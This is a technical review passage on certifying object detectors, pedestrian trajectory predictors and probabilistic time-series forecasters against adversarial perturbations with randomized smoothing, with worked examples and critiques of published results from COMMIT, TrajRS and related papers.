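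Lébé and colleagues' limited-sensitivity detectors take about twice as long to train as ordinary ones but need only one run per image. Their most constrained version scored 20.3 under the runway attack that reduced the ordinary SSD to 1.6. This result was measured against known attacks and doesn't guarantee robustness to others.

Even a fast certificate might not make a system secure. Cullen and colleagues warn that users who hear "guarantee" may feel falsely secure and drop other protections. Certificates can also help attackers who see them, by showing where searching for a successful perturbation is pointless, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing them only to trusted users.

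They also consider the opposing view that any proved improvement makes a model safer, even if it is incomplete. They accept this in principle but expect overconfidence to outweigh the benefit. Overconfidence seems less likely to do so for object detection at present, because few people would feel protected by a certified average precision of 4%.

The certificates for individual boxes may be more useful than the overall score. Cullen and colleagues argue that users can learn something reliable only from a missing certificate, which marks a prediction as suspect. Chiang and colleagues' figures similarly put a red cross on any box that an attack might remove or relabel, and they show the farthest positions of each box with dotted lines. Since only about half of the reported boxes were certifiably correct even at a threshold of 0.8, a system that relied on these certificates would need another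 way to check most of the rest, such as a second sensor.

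## Vehicle detection with camera and lidar: 3D boxes under rotation and shift

The MS-COCO certificates cover changes of a fraction of a grey level. A slight turn of a car changes its image far more. Suppose the turn alters 1,500 colour values by 0.2 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change then has length √(1,500 × 0.04), or about 7.7. At σ = 0.25 this is 31 times σ, while the certificates with 2,000 copies stopped at about 2.5 times σ.

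A car's turn is a very restricted change to the image, because the angle alone determines every pixel. In *COMMIT*, Huang, Chu and colleagues use this restriction to certify detectors against a car ahead that turns or moves further away. They apply median smoothing at many closely spaced angles or distances and join the resulting guarantees. They call it the first certificate for systems that combine sensors, although *MMCert*, a certified defence for models with several kinds of input, also appeared in 2024.

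### One car, one box

The detectors take a camera image and a point cloud, the set of 3D positions where a lidar's laser beams hit something. For each object they return a label, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a 3D box. Seven numbers describe the box: three for its centre, three for its width, height and length, and one for its rotation about the vertical axis.

Huang and colleagues certify only the vehicle directly ahead. They keep the highest-confidence vehicle box from each noisy copy, so they need no bins or sorting. They then try to prove that, for every angle or distance in a given range, the median confidence is at least 0.8 and the median box has an IoU (now a ratio of volumes) of at least 0.5 with the true box.

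Matching would become a problem again if a second vehicle sometimes scored higher than the first. Huang and colleagues say the alignment method from Chiang and colleagues makes the extension to several objects straightforward. That seems optimistic, given how much the intervals on MS-COCO widened when boxes changed slots.

### Separate noise for each sensor

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, while lidar coordinates are distances, so one noise level need not suit both. *COMMIT* therefore allows separate noise levels, σₓ for the image and σₚ for the point cloud.

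The percentile theorem still applies after a change of units. Multiplying every lidar coordinate by σₓ/σₚ gives the noise a standard deviation of σₓ in both inputs. If a physical change alters the image by a length Mₓ and the point cloud by Mₚ, the rescaled change has length √(Mₓ² + (σₓ/σₚ)²Mₚ²). Dividing by σₓ gives the ratio that replaces ε/σ:

ρ = √((Mₓ/σₓ)² + (Mₚ/σₚ)²).

For example, let Mₓ = 0.2 with σₓ = 0.25, and Mₚ = 0.3 with σₚ = 0.5. The ratios M/σ are 0.8 and 0.6, and the combined ratio is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. The median then stays between the 15.9th and 84.1th percentiles. With noise of 0.25 on both sensors, the lidar ratio would be 1.2 and the combined ratio 1.44, which widens the limits to the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles.

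Huang and colleagues, however, gave both sensors the same level in their experiments, 0.25 for rotation and 0.5 for shifts. Whether separate levels improve the certificates in practice remains untested.

### Covering a range of angles

The certificate starts from a grid of angles. At each angle, a simulator produces the image and point cloud, and the user runs the detector on noisy copies and computes the percentile limits. The ratio ρ must cover the change from the grid angle to any other angle in the same small interval. Every angle in the range belongs to some interval, so the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit hold for the whole range.

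For rotation, Huang and colleagues divided the range from −30° to 30° into 600 intervals of 0.1° and used 1,000 noisy copies for each, for a total of 600,000 detector runs per scenario. For shifts, they divided distances of 10 to 15 metres into 500 intervals of one centimetre.

The intervals have to be this small because ρ has a maximum value. For an overall confidence level of 95%, each of the 600 intervals may fail with probability at most 0.05/600, or one in 12,000. With 1,000 copies, the limits are then finite only for ρ up to about 2.35. At σ = 0.25, a turn of 0.1° may therefore change the image and point cloud by a combined length of at most 0.59.

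This allowance for failures is slightly too large for boxes. Each box is described by seven numbers, which have 14 limits in total (a lower and an upper limit for each), but the published procedure divides the 5% only by the number of intervals. Dividing it by 14 × 600 = 8,400 would restore the stated confidence and lower the ceiling on ρ only to about 2.26.

Chiang and colleagues can certify any single image, but the grid in this method requires the same scene at hundreds of angles. A car on the road sees only one of those angles, so this method is suited to testing a detector before deployment. The deployed detector must still process many noisy copies of each frame.

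### The gaps between grid points

Nobody can render every angle in an interval, so the largest change in the input within it has to be determined from a finite number of comparisons. Huang and colleagues compare the inputs at the interval's two ends and assume that no two angles inside it produce inputs that differ by more. They call this the fine-partition assumption and acknowledge that it is hard to prove.

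The assumption can fail. For example, a reflection might appear on a rear window only in the middle of an interval, so that the two end images match but the middle one differs. Point clouds can change even more abruptly, because a lidar beam that grazes a wing mirror at both ends of the interval might miss it in between and hit a wall 20 metres behind.

To check the assumption, Huang and colleagues drew random pairs of angles from 0.06° windows and random pairs of distances from 7-centimetre windows, at six locations in the simulator. The images in a pair never differed by more than the images at the two ends of the window. This makes large violations unlikely for images, but the rotation windows were narrower than the 0.1° intervals in the certificate, and the check did not include point clouds.

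An earlier grid method for image classifiers, *TSS* (2020), proves this step for pictures rotated in their own plane. It uses the picture's colours to calculate a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the squared difference between two rotated pictures can change with the angle. The user measures this difference at many extra angles between grid points and adds an allowance, based on the constant, for the angles not measured. The extra angles take little compute because they don't require running the classifier. With 556 grid angles and 200 extra ones in each gap, the calculation took under two seconds for a small photograph.

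No such formula exists for a turning car, because turning reveals some surfaces and hides others. Rendering extra angles would still test the assumption much more thoroughly, and would take little computation compared with 600,000 detector runs.

A proof may be possible for the camera. In *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate limits on every pixel's colour that hold across a continuous range of camera positions. They divided a one-metre camera movement near a truck into small steps and proved that a detector's confidence stayed above a threshold in 42% of them. Sampling found no failure in 47%, so the proof missed few steps that could have passed. The calculation took about six hours. The method covers images but not lidar, and it assumes that the digital reconstruction of the scene matches reality.

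### Bounding the overlap of 3D boxes

For 2D axis-aligned boxes, checking 16 extreme boxes is enough to find the lowest IoU. This shortcut can fail when boxes rotate, because the angle that gives the lowest IoU may lie inside the interval rather than at an endpoint. For example, a square rotated about its center by 0° or 90° has an IoU of 1 with the original square, but one rotated by 45° has an IoU of 0.71.

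Huang and colleagues instead find a lower bound on the shared volume and an upper bound on the combined volume. Both volumes grow with the predicted box, so they compute the lower bound from the box's smallest permitted size and the upper bound from its largest.

Seen from above, the predicted box is a rectangle. The limits on its centre and angle define a region that contains every position the rectangle could take. The rectangle cannot stick out of the true car's footprint by more area than this whole region does. The area it shares with the footprint is therefore at least its own area minus the part of the region outside the footprint. Multiplying by the smallest possible vertical overlap gives a volume, and the result is

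IoU ≥ h₁(w₋l₋ − A₋) / (V + w₊l₊h₊ − h₂(w₊l₊ − A₊)).

Here V is the true box's volume, and w, l and h are the predicted width, length and height. The signs mark their smallest and largest values. A is the area of the region outside the footprint for a box of that size, and h₁ and h₂ are the smallest vertical overlaps for the smallest and largest heights.

This bound is valid but loose. Suppose a car is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and the certificate fixes everything about its box except the centre, which can move by up to 20 centimetres in each horizontal direction. In the worst case, the shared area is 4.3 × 1.6 = 6.88 square metres and the IoU is 0.74. The region of possible positions measures 4.9 × 2.2 metres, which leaves 2.68 square metres outside the car's footprint. The formula subtracts this from the footprint's 8.1 square metres and guarantees an IoU of only 0.50. The bound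 is loose because it counts the strips on all four sides, although a box that sticks out at the front cannot also stick out at the back.

An exact calculation would allow the centre to move 46 centimetres before the IoU fell to 0.5, more than twice as far as the formula allows. The formula guarantees an IoU of 0.8 only if the centre stays within 7 centimetres. In the experiments with four detectors in the long version of *COMMIT*, no detector was certified at 0.8 in any scenario.

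### Results in a driving simulator

Huang and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained the detectors on 3,500 frames from one simulated town, with Gaussian noise added, and certified them in 62 scenarios for rotation and 62 for shifts. The scenarios use 15 locations and vary the colour of the car ahead and whether buildings and pedestrians are present.

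MonoCon uses only the camera, SECOND uses only the lidar, and CLOCs, FocalsConv and MVX-Net combine both. The table gives the share of rotation scenarios in which the confidence certifiably stays at or above 0.8, and the share in which the IoU certifiably stays at or above 0.5.

| Detector | Sensors | Confidence, ±10° | Confidence, ±30° | IoU, ±10° | IoU, ±20° | IoU, ±30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
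| MonoCon | Camera | 75.81% | 75.81% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 88.71% | 50.00% | 100% | 69.35% | 53.23% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Both | 100% | 99.71% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At ±30°, FocalsConv has the best detection result, 100.00%, but the car's position is never certified. CLOCs has the best IoU result, certifying the position in 53.23% of scenarios and the detection in half.

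At ±30°, the best combined system beats the best single-sensor system by 24.19 percentage points on detection (the text of *COMMIT* gives 25.19, apparently a subtraction error) and by 53.23 points on IoU. Huang and colleagues conclude that combining sensors makes detectors more robust. The results for narrower ranges support this less clearly. At ±20°, the lidar-only SECOND certifies the IoU in every scenario, while the combined system CLOCs does so in only 69%.

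SECOND's figures are doubtful. A separate breakdown in the appendix of *COMMIT* covers 15 of the same 62 scenarios and gives SECOND a certified IoU of 0% at ±10°, even when the required IoU is only 0.3. The two results cannot both be right. The MVX-Net figure of 99.71% must also be wrong. Percentages of 62 scenarios move in steps of about 1.6 points, so 99.71% is not a possible value. It is also too high, because the smoothed MVX-Net stayed above the threshold in only 93.55% of scenarios under attack, and a valid lower bound cannot exceed that.

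The confidence threshold also affects the comparison. At a threshold of 0.8, SECOND scores 0% on detection because its confidence tends to be lower than that. At a threshold of 0.5, its certified detection at ±25° is 100%, compared with 68% for CLOCs.

The detectors rank differently under shift than under rotation. For distances from 10 to 15 metres, CLOCs certifies the IoU in 48.39% of scenarios, while the other detectors certify it in none. FocalsConv drops from 100% certified detection under rotation to 0% under shift, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its heavy reliance on image features.

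Doubling the noise level σ to 0.5 in the ±30° rotation test raised certified detection from 50% to 79% for CLOCs but lowered it from 76% to 31% for MonoCon.

The attack in these experiments tried 6,000 angles, spaced 0.01° apart, and kept the worst result. Because only the angle varies, this is close to an exhaustive search, so it measures the looseness of the certificate far better than the 20-step attack on MS-COCO did. The bounds for detection are fairly tight. MonoCon's confidence held up under attack in 81% of scenarios, and 76% were certified. The bounds for IoU are often very loose. MVX-Net's smoothed boxes kept an IoU of at least 0.5 at every tested angle in all 62 scenarios, yet none of the scenarios was certified.

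Dense testing is therefore a serious alternative to certification here. The certificate's main advantage is that it covers the angles between the tested ones, but that coverage depends on the fine-partition assumption.

### From the simulator to the road

All the detectors scored 100% on unaltered CARLA scenes. On the moderate car-detection task of KITTI, a benchmark recorded on real roads, the four that use lidar have average precisions of 78% to 86%, but MonoCon reaches only 19%. A certificate for a simulated scene is of little use in judging a detector that often fails on real ones.

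*Synth It Like KITTI* (Marcus, Vogel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways CARLA's lidar differs from a real one. Its beams hit a coarse outline of each moving vehicle and stop at the windows, whereas real beams partly pass through glass. CARLA also reports the wrong box size for some vehicle models, which would distort any IoU measured against those boxes. Earlier detectors trained only on synthetic data did far worse on real roads, but Marcus and colleagues narrowed the gap considerably by correcting such faults and varying the scenes more.

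The threat is also narrow, because only the angle or distance of one car changes, and it does so consistently for both sensors. An attacker might instead interfere with only one sensor. Zhou and Wu (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five systems that combine a camera with radar and found that moderate changes to the camera input alone severely degraded their performance. With Mₚ set to zero, *COMMIT*'s formula for ρ could in principle cover a camera-only attack, but only for image changes as small as those in the MS-COCO experiments.

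## Pedestrian paths: unbounded outputs and several possible futures

A car needs to detect pedestrians and predict where they will be a few seconds later. Trajectory predictors estimate this from each person's recent positions. On TrajNet++, a benchmark of people walking through crowded places, the input is nine positions and the output is the next 12, which cover 4.8 seconds. Each position has two coordinates in metres, so the base model takes 18 numbers and outputs 24.

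The 24 outputs have no natural limit, unlike the edges of a box, which must lie within the image. Bahari and colleagues compared mean and median smoothing by certifying these predictors with both.

The certificates used an ε of 0.1 metres, which limits the Euclidean length of the change across all 18 inputs. An adversary could therefore move one observed position by 10 centimetres or all nine by 3.3 centimetres each. Ordinary tracking errors are probably at least this large. On MS-COCO, by contrast, the certificates covered only changes so small on average that rounding to whole grey levels would remove them.

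### Clipped averages against medians

Unlike median smoothing, mean smoothing needs a known range for each output. Bahari and colleagues get these ranges with a method they call adaptive clamping. They run the base model on every path in the training set, record the smallest and largest value of each of the 24 outputs, and clip every noisy prediction to these limits. Clipping may cut the predicted path short for someone who walks faster than anyone in the training set.

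The recorded range has to cover everyone in the training data, whichever way they walked. Suppose the predicted final position along one axis ranges from −6 to 6 metres, and the noisy predictions for one person average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. With σ = 0.2 metres and ε/σ = 0.5, the certified interval for the average is −2.3 to 2.3 metres. If the predictions are roughly normal, the interval for the median is only −0.3 to 0.3 metres.

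In the experiments by Bahari and colleagues, median smoothing gave considerably narrower intervals than mean smoothing, though they show this only in a graph and give no figures for the mean. They suggest that predictors react strongly to noise and produce outliers, which distort an average more than a median. The wide clipping range is a more direct explanation. They also used the basic certificate for averages, and the sharper one from Kumar and colleagues would probably have reduced the gap.

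### Measuring a certified path

The limits for the two coordinates of a future position form a rectangle on the ground, so a certified path is a series of 12 rectangles. Bahari and colleagues found that the rectangles grow with each time step, so the last position is the hardest to bound tightly.

The usual measure of accuracy is the final displacement error, the distance between the predicted and true positions at the last step. To measure the size of the last rectangle, Bahari and colleagues use half the length of its diagonal, which they call the final bound half-diameter:

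½√((u₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − l₂)²),

where l and u are the lower and upper limits for each coordinate. A rectangle of 1.2 by 1.6 metres has a half-diameter of 1 metre.

The certified final displacement error measures accuracy and stability together. It is the distance from the true position to the farthest point of the rectangle, so no allowed perturbation can make the smoothed model's error exceed this distance.

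### Removing the noise before predicting

A person walking at 1.3 metres per second covers about half a metre per time step, so noise with σ = 0.28 metres makes a straight walk look like staggering. Bahari and colleagues therefore run a denoiser before the predictor, as Chiang and colleagues did before their detector.

The 2024 version of the paper uses a Wiener filter as the denoiser, a classical method that estimates how much of a signal's variation is noise and damps it accordingly. This works because walking paths usually bend gradually, while the noise jumps at every time step. The filter reduced noise of 0.24 metres to 0.16 metres, compared with 0.18 metres for a moving average. The 2025 version replaces the filter with a small diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in stages, which reduced the noise to 0.14 metres.

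Denoising narrowed the certified rectangles by about a third at equal accuracy. For the predictor EqMotion with an error of 1.2 metres, the half-diameter fell from 1.20 to 0.78 metres. Both versions of the paper report the same figures but use different denoisers, so it is unclear which denoiser produced them.

### Results on TrajNet++

Bahari and colleagues drew 100 noisy copies of each path and tried noise levels from 0.08 to 0.4 metres. The table shows their results with median smoothing for three neural networks and for Social-Force, a rule-based model of how people move around each other. Errors are in metres. The collision rate is the share of test cases in which the predicted path hits a neighbour. The certified rate counts every case in which a neighbour is inside the certified region.

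| Base model | Error before smoothing | Error after smoothing | Certified error | Collision rate after smoothing | Certified collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 | 10.6% | 57% |
| Social-Force | 1.25 | 1.26 | 2.27 | 8.0% | 46% |

Smoothing reduces accuracy only slightly here, whereas it reduced YOLOv3's score on MS-COCO by a third. The guarantees are still loose for navigating a crowd. The certified errors are nearly twice the ordinary ones, and a robot that stopped for every collision it could not rule out would stop in about half of the test cases.

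More noise narrows the rectangles but makes the predictions less accurate. Bahari and colleagues needed σ = 0.16 for D-Pool, 0.28 for EqMotion and 0.32 for AutoBot to reach a half-diameter of 0.72 metres. With very large σ, the noise hides the observed path, and the predictions become stable but useless because they are nearly the same for every pedestrian.

Bahari and colleagues conclude that the most accurate predictor is not necessarily the most robust, because EqMotion has the lowest ordinary error and D-Pool the lowest certified error. The evidence is weak, since the two predictors' certified errors differ by only 7 centimetres and smoothing reduced D-Pool's accuracy more than EqMotion's. The comparison at equal accuracy also differs between the two versions of the paper. In the 2024 version, at an error of 1.21 metres, D-Pool's half-diameter is 1.1 metres and EqMotion's is 0.77. In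 the 2025 version, D-Pool has the smaller rectangles whenever the error is below 1.25 metres.

To see what the guarantee adds, Bahari and colleagues attacked the unsmoothed EqMotion with perturbations of length 0.1 metres on part of the test data. The attack raised its error from 1.12 to 1.73 metres. The smoothed model's certified worst-case error was slightly higher, at 1.87 metres, but a stronger attack might push the unsmoothed model's error beyond that.

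The published limits also leave out sampling error, because the pseudo-code in the 2024 version reads them directly from the 100 outputs. At σ = 0.2, the upper limit is the 69.1st percentile, or roughly the 69th of 100 sorted values. To be 99.9% confident of a valid limit, the user would have to take about the 84th value. For roughly normal outputs, this would widen the margin from 0.5 to 0.97 standard deviations. With 2,000 copies instead of 100, the margin would be about 0.59.

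Using more noisy copies may be practical because these networks are small. One EqMotion prediction took 0.07 seconds on a single graphics card, and 100 noisy copies processed in parallel took 0.1 seconds.

### Noise that follows the laws of motion

Adding independent noise to every position produces paths that no person or vehicle could follow. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) compared this method with adding noise to a vehicle's control inputs, such as its acceleration, and recalculating the positions, which made impossible turns less likely. They used mean smoothing with 20 copies and computed no certificates.

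On recordings from German roundabouts, an attack limited to 0.25 metres raised the average error of the predictor Trajectron++ from 0.12 to 4.99 metres. Smoothing with position noise of 0.25 metres reduced the error under attack to 1.41 metres. Also training the model with noise reduced it further, to 1.17 metres with position noise and 0.49 with control noise. However, smoothing increased the error when there was no attack, to 0.38 metres even for the model trained with control noise.

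For another predictor, ADAPT, position noise nearly tripled the error on the unaltered roundabout data, from 0.54 to 1.50 metres, while control noise of comparable strength lowered it to 0.49 metres. A certificate could also use control noise, because the percentile theorem applies to any inputs with Gaussian noise. But ε would then limit the change in the controls, and a small early change in acceleration can shift later positions a long way. Schumann and colleagues leave open whether certified regions for trajectories would be narrow enough to be useful.

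### More than one plausible future

Everything so far assumes a single best prediction. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example without one, in which a car approaching a junction may either turn left in front of an oncoming vehicle or wait for it to pass. A good predictor gives some probability to each.

Suppose that in 60% of the noisy predictions the car turns and ends up 4 metres to the left and 3 metres ahead, and in the other 40% it stays where it is. The average is 2.4 metres to the left and 1.8 metres ahead, in the middle of the junction, where the car ends up in neither case. The median is the completed turn, which is a real possibility, but it leaves out the possibility that the car stays where it is.

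The certified rectangle for the median is also too wide, as it was for a box edge with two clusters of positions. At ε/σ = 0.5, it runs from 0 to 4 metres sideways and from 0 to 3 metres ahead, which covers both futures and all the ground between them. If the car waits in only 25% of the predictions, the rectangle shrinks to the single point where the turn ends, which leaves out the real possibility that the car waits.

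With three or more possible futures, even the median may be far from all of them. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to end up 5 metres to the left and 1 metre ahead, 6 metres straight ahead, or 5 metres to the right and 2 metres ahead. Taking the median of each coordinate separately gives a point 2 metres straight ahead, which is 4 metres from the nearest of the three predictions.

### Certifying the best of 20 predictions

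Many predictors return several paths for each input. One version of EqMotion returns 20, and researchers usually score such models by the predicted path closest to the one the person actually took. In 2024, Bahari and colleagues applied this convention to certification. For each noisy copy of the input, they kept the prediction closest to the true path, then took the median and percentile limits of the kept paths.

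The theorem still holds, because choosing the path closest to a fixed true path is a fixed rule. But nobody knows the true path when a car has to decide whether to brake, so the car couldn't compute the smoothed prediction or its limits. Researchers can therefore use the method only to score a model on recorded data.

This rule also makes the model look more stable than it is. With it, EqMotion's error fell from 1.13 to 0.39 metres and its half-diameter from 0.99 to 0.51. Some of this improvement comes from using the true path to select predictions, which pulls the selected predictions towards the same place in every noisy copy.

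The 2025 version instead certifies each of the 20 outputs separately, assuming that each represents one kind of behaviour. This gives a half-diameter of 0.64 metres. The true path is still needed to pick the output that counts towards the score, but a car could compute all 20 chains of rectangles without it. The width of the rectangles depends on whether each output represents the same behaviour across noisy copies. If the fifth output is a left turn in some copies and a right turn in others, its rectangles have to cover both. The same matching problem widened the intervals for boxes on MS-COCO.

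### Certifying the distance to the true path

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, avoid combining paths for the guarantee. They ask a yes-or-no question about each noisy copy: are the predictions within a distance s of the true path? One version of the question considers only the best of k predictions, and the other considers all of them. If the answer is yes with probability p, the bound on yes-or-no events keeps that probability at or above one half for every perturbation up to length

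R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.4 metres and p = 0.99, for example, R is 0.93 metres.

For the best-of-20 version, Zhang and colleagues tested smoothed predictors on random samples from two benchmarks, with 10,000 noisy copies of each input. On the ETH/UCY pedestrian recordings, they set s to 2 metres. The effect on accuracy varied by predictor. At σ = 1 metre, smoothing reduced MID's average error from 0.27 to 0.21 metres but raised MemoNet's from 0.21 to 0.59 metres. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvements to a clustering step that makes the reported paths less random.

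There is much less evidence for the stricter version, because the published table covers only one pedestrian from each benchmark. This version required 1,000 predictions for each of 1,000 noisy copies, or a million in total. A copy passed if, at a set confidence level, at least 99% of its predictions were within s, so "all predictions" allows some exceptions.

For the ETH/UCY pedestrian, with σ = 0.3 and s = 2 metres, MID and Trajectron++ reached a radius of 0.73 metres, the most that 1,000 copies can certify at this noise level. MemoNet and a fourth predictor, AgentFormer, received no certificate until s was 3 metres. At s = 5 metres, MemoNet's radius was 0.56 metres and AgentFormer's was 0.70 metres. But a 5-metre limit on the average error is very loose, since predicting that someone walking at 1.3 metres per second will stand still gives an average error of only about 3.4 metres.

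The radius also applies to the target pedestrian and all neighbours together, although the paper's definition of robustness lets an adversary move each person by the full radius. If the adversary alters four people's paths equally, a total radius of 0.73 metres allows only 0.37 metres per person.

Like the best-of-20 method from Bahari and colleagues, *TrajRS* takes the true path as an input, so it suits testing before deployment. Its theorem guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies still pass under attack, but doesn't cover the path that the smoothed model reports, which the procedure chooses in a separate step.

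### Smoothing each future separately

Clustered α-smoothing, from Figueiredo and colleagues, keeps the possible futures separate and does not need the true path. It sorts the noisy predictions into groups, such as "turn" and "wait", and averages each coordinate within each group after dropping a fraction α of the values at each end. The smoothed model then returns one of these group averages at random, each with probability equal to its group's share of the predictions. As α approaches one half, each group average becomes a median.

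The certificate is a set of boxes, one per group, with a lower bound on the probability that the smoothed output lands in one of them. The user first chooses boxes that contain most of each group's predictions. The bound on yes-or-no events then limits how much an attack can change the share of predictions in each group and in each box.

Trimming makes the bound much stronger. Suppose a group has 30 predictions and α is 0.2, so the smoothing drops six values at each end. If at most six predictions lie outside the box, trimming removes every value beyond its limits, and the group average must lie inside. When each prediction has a 90% chance of landing in the box, the probability that at most six fall outside is 97%. Without trimming, the guarantee would require all 30 to land inside, and the probability of that is only 4%. To get the final bound, Figueiredo and colleagues add up these probabilities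 over all group sizes and find the worst combination of group shares that an attack could produce.

In the junction example, the method outputs both the turn and the wait, and can certify two small boxes instead of one large rectangle. The probabilities of these two outcomes are less certain, since at ε/σ = 0.5 an attack could move the probability of waiting from 40% to anywhere between about 23% and 60%.

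Figueiredo and colleagues tested the method on recordings from a driving simulator, in which people decided whether to turn left in front of an oncoming vehicle. The base model, TrajFlow, receives the acceleration and curvature for nine steps and predicts 20 positions over the next two seconds. The researchers divided the predictions into "stay" and "go" by where each one ended.

The experiment used the 2-Wasserstein distance to measure how much each smoothing method distorted the base model's predictions under noise on 200 inputs. This is the smallest root-mean-square distance that predictions have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It averaged 3.80 for clustered α-smoothing, 4.70 for mean smoothing and 5.18 for α-smoothing without groups. Clustering therefore reduced the distance for α-smoothing by 27%, from about 1.16 to 0.85 metres per position when spread over the 20 positions.

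The experiment measures this distance from the smoothed predictions to the noisy base model's predictions, not to what drivers did, although the abstract calls it the distance to the "groundtruth distribution". Leaving the noisy predictions unsmoothed would give a distance of zero. The 27% therefore shows that grouping preserves more of the variety in the base model's predictions, not that it makes the predictions more accurate.

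A second test did use the drivers' actual behaviour. The oncoming car proceeded only if the model gave at least a 95% probability that the other driver would wait. Both cars proceeded in 2.5% of cases with clustered α-smoothing, 7.5% with mean smoothing and 16.5% with plain α-smoothing. Clustering helped because the model's predictions stayed uncertain when both futures were plausible. But a car that never proceeded would score 0%, so part of the benefit may come from extra caution.

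The certificate's theorem requires the same division into groups for the original and the attacked input, but the published algorithm derives the groups from the noisy predictions for the input it receives. In deployment, an attack could therefore change the groups as well as the predictions. Fixing the definitions of "stay" and "go" before any input arrives would close this gap for a junction with two known options. Such definitions are harder to write for a pedestrian in an open square, and Figueiredo and colleagues note that the guaranteed probability can fall as the number of groups grows.

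## Probabilistic time-series forecasts: bounding the change in a whole distribution

A shop that orders stock needs to know the most likely demand and how high demand might go. Probabilistic forecasters therefore output a distribution over future values instead of a single number. A certificate for such a forecaster has to bound how far the whole distribution can move when someone alters the past data.

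DeepAR, a standard forecaster of this kind, is a neural network that reads the past values of a series and outputs a distribution for the next one. It draws a random value from this distribution, treats the draw as a real observation, and moves on to the following step. After 24 steps it has produced one possible future, called a sample path. A hundred paths give a hundred values for each future step, and the user reads the quantiles from these. (Quantiles are percentiles on a scale from 0 to 1, so the 0.9 quantile is the 90th percentile.)

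A certificate for one number may not rule out an attack on the rest of the distribution. Suppose an attack leaves the median demand forecast at 100 units but lowers the 90th percentile from 150 to 110. A shop that orders up to the 90th percentile will run out of stock more often.

Newer forecasters are also vulnerable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six models trained on large collections of time series, including Chronos and TimesFM. Small changes to the input could reverse a predicted trend, add a steady drift or rescale the forecast. The input values just before the forecast were the most vulnerable. The study identifies some designs that may resist attacks better, but it gives no guarantees.

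### The average gap between quantiles

Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, measure the change in a forecast with the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between the quantiles of two distributions:

W₁(F, G) = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du.

Here F⁻¹(u) and G⁻¹(u) are the two distributions' quantiles at level u. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 80, 100, 120 or 140 before an attack, and 80, 100, 130 or 170 after it. The quantiles differ by 0, 0, 10 and 30, so the distance is the average, 10.

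This distance also limits how far an attack can move many quantities that depend on the forecast. If W₁ is at most 10, the mean moves by at most 10. If each unsold unit costs the shop $2, the expected cost of unsold stock changes by at most $20, whatever the order size. But a single quantile can move by more than W₁, as the highest value does in the example.

Yoon and colleagues call a forecaster robust if every perturbation below a given size moves the forecast for each future step by less than a given W₁ distance. Because this definition treats each step separately, it misses changes in how the steps depend on each other. Suppose demand on each of two days is either 50 or 150, with equal probability, and one day is always high and the other low. The total is then always 200. If an attack makes the two days rise and fall together, the total becomes 100 or 300, although neither day's own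 distribution has changed. A user who cares about the total can certify it directly, since it is also a single number computed from each sample path.

### Mixing the forecasts from noisy histories

To smooth a forecaster, the user adds Gaussian noise to the past values, draws one sample path, and repeats this with fresh noise. The pooled paths form the smoothed forecast. If F_x(r) is the probability that the base forecaster, given the history x, outputs a value at or below r, the smoothed forecaster's probability is

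G_x(r) = E[F_{x+Z}(r)],

where Z is the noise. The result is a mixture of forecasts, not an average of them. If demand will be either 100 or 300 depending on a promotion, the mixture keeps both possibilities, while an average could land near 200. Figueiredo and colleagues needed to sort predictions into groups because their method averages them.

Smoothing also adds much less computation here than in object detection. DeepAR already draws about a hundred paths, so smoothing requires no extra ones, although the network has to process a hundred noisy histories instead of one.

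The main drawback of smoothing is that it widens the forecast. Suppose a forecaster predicts tomorrow's value as today's value plus a normal error with standard deviation 3. Smoothing with noise of σ = 4 gives a forecast with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. A shop that uses the smoothed forecast will hold more spare stock than the base forecast would require.

### How far the mixture can move

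For any threshold r, "tomorrow's value is at or below r" is a yes-or-no event with probability G_x(r). The bound on such events still applies when the forecaster itself is random, because F_x(r) always lies between 0 and 1. Applying it at every threshold gives the percentile theorem again. After a perturbation of length ε, the quantile at level u lies between the original quantiles at levels

Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) − ε/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) + ε/σ).

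These limits hold for every level at once.

Yoon and colleagues prove a related result about the total change. Their Theorem 1 limits the W₁ distance per unit of perturbation as the perturbation shrinks to zero:

lim sup W₁(G_x, G_{x+δ}) / ‖δ‖₂ ≤ (1/σ) ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(G_x(r))) dr,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and the integral runs over all thresholds r. The expression inside the integral, divided by σ, is the fastest rate at which an attack can change the probability G_x(r), the same limit that applies to averages of outputs between 0 and 1. W₁ also equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, so integrating these rates over all thresholds limits the change in W₁.

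If the smoothed forecast is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, then Φ⁻¹(G_x(r)) = (r − m)/s. The integral of φ((r − m)/s) over r is s, so the sensitivity is at most s/σ.

A version for perturbations of any size does not appear in the paper but follows from the quantile bound. *Derivation:* the original quantile at level u is m + sΦ⁻¹(u). After an attack of length ε, it lies between m + s(Φ⁻¹(u) − ε/σ) and m + s(Φ⁻¹(u) + ε/σ). Every quantile therefore moves by at most sε/σ, and so does their average:

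W₁(G_x, G_{x+δ}) ≤ sε/σ.

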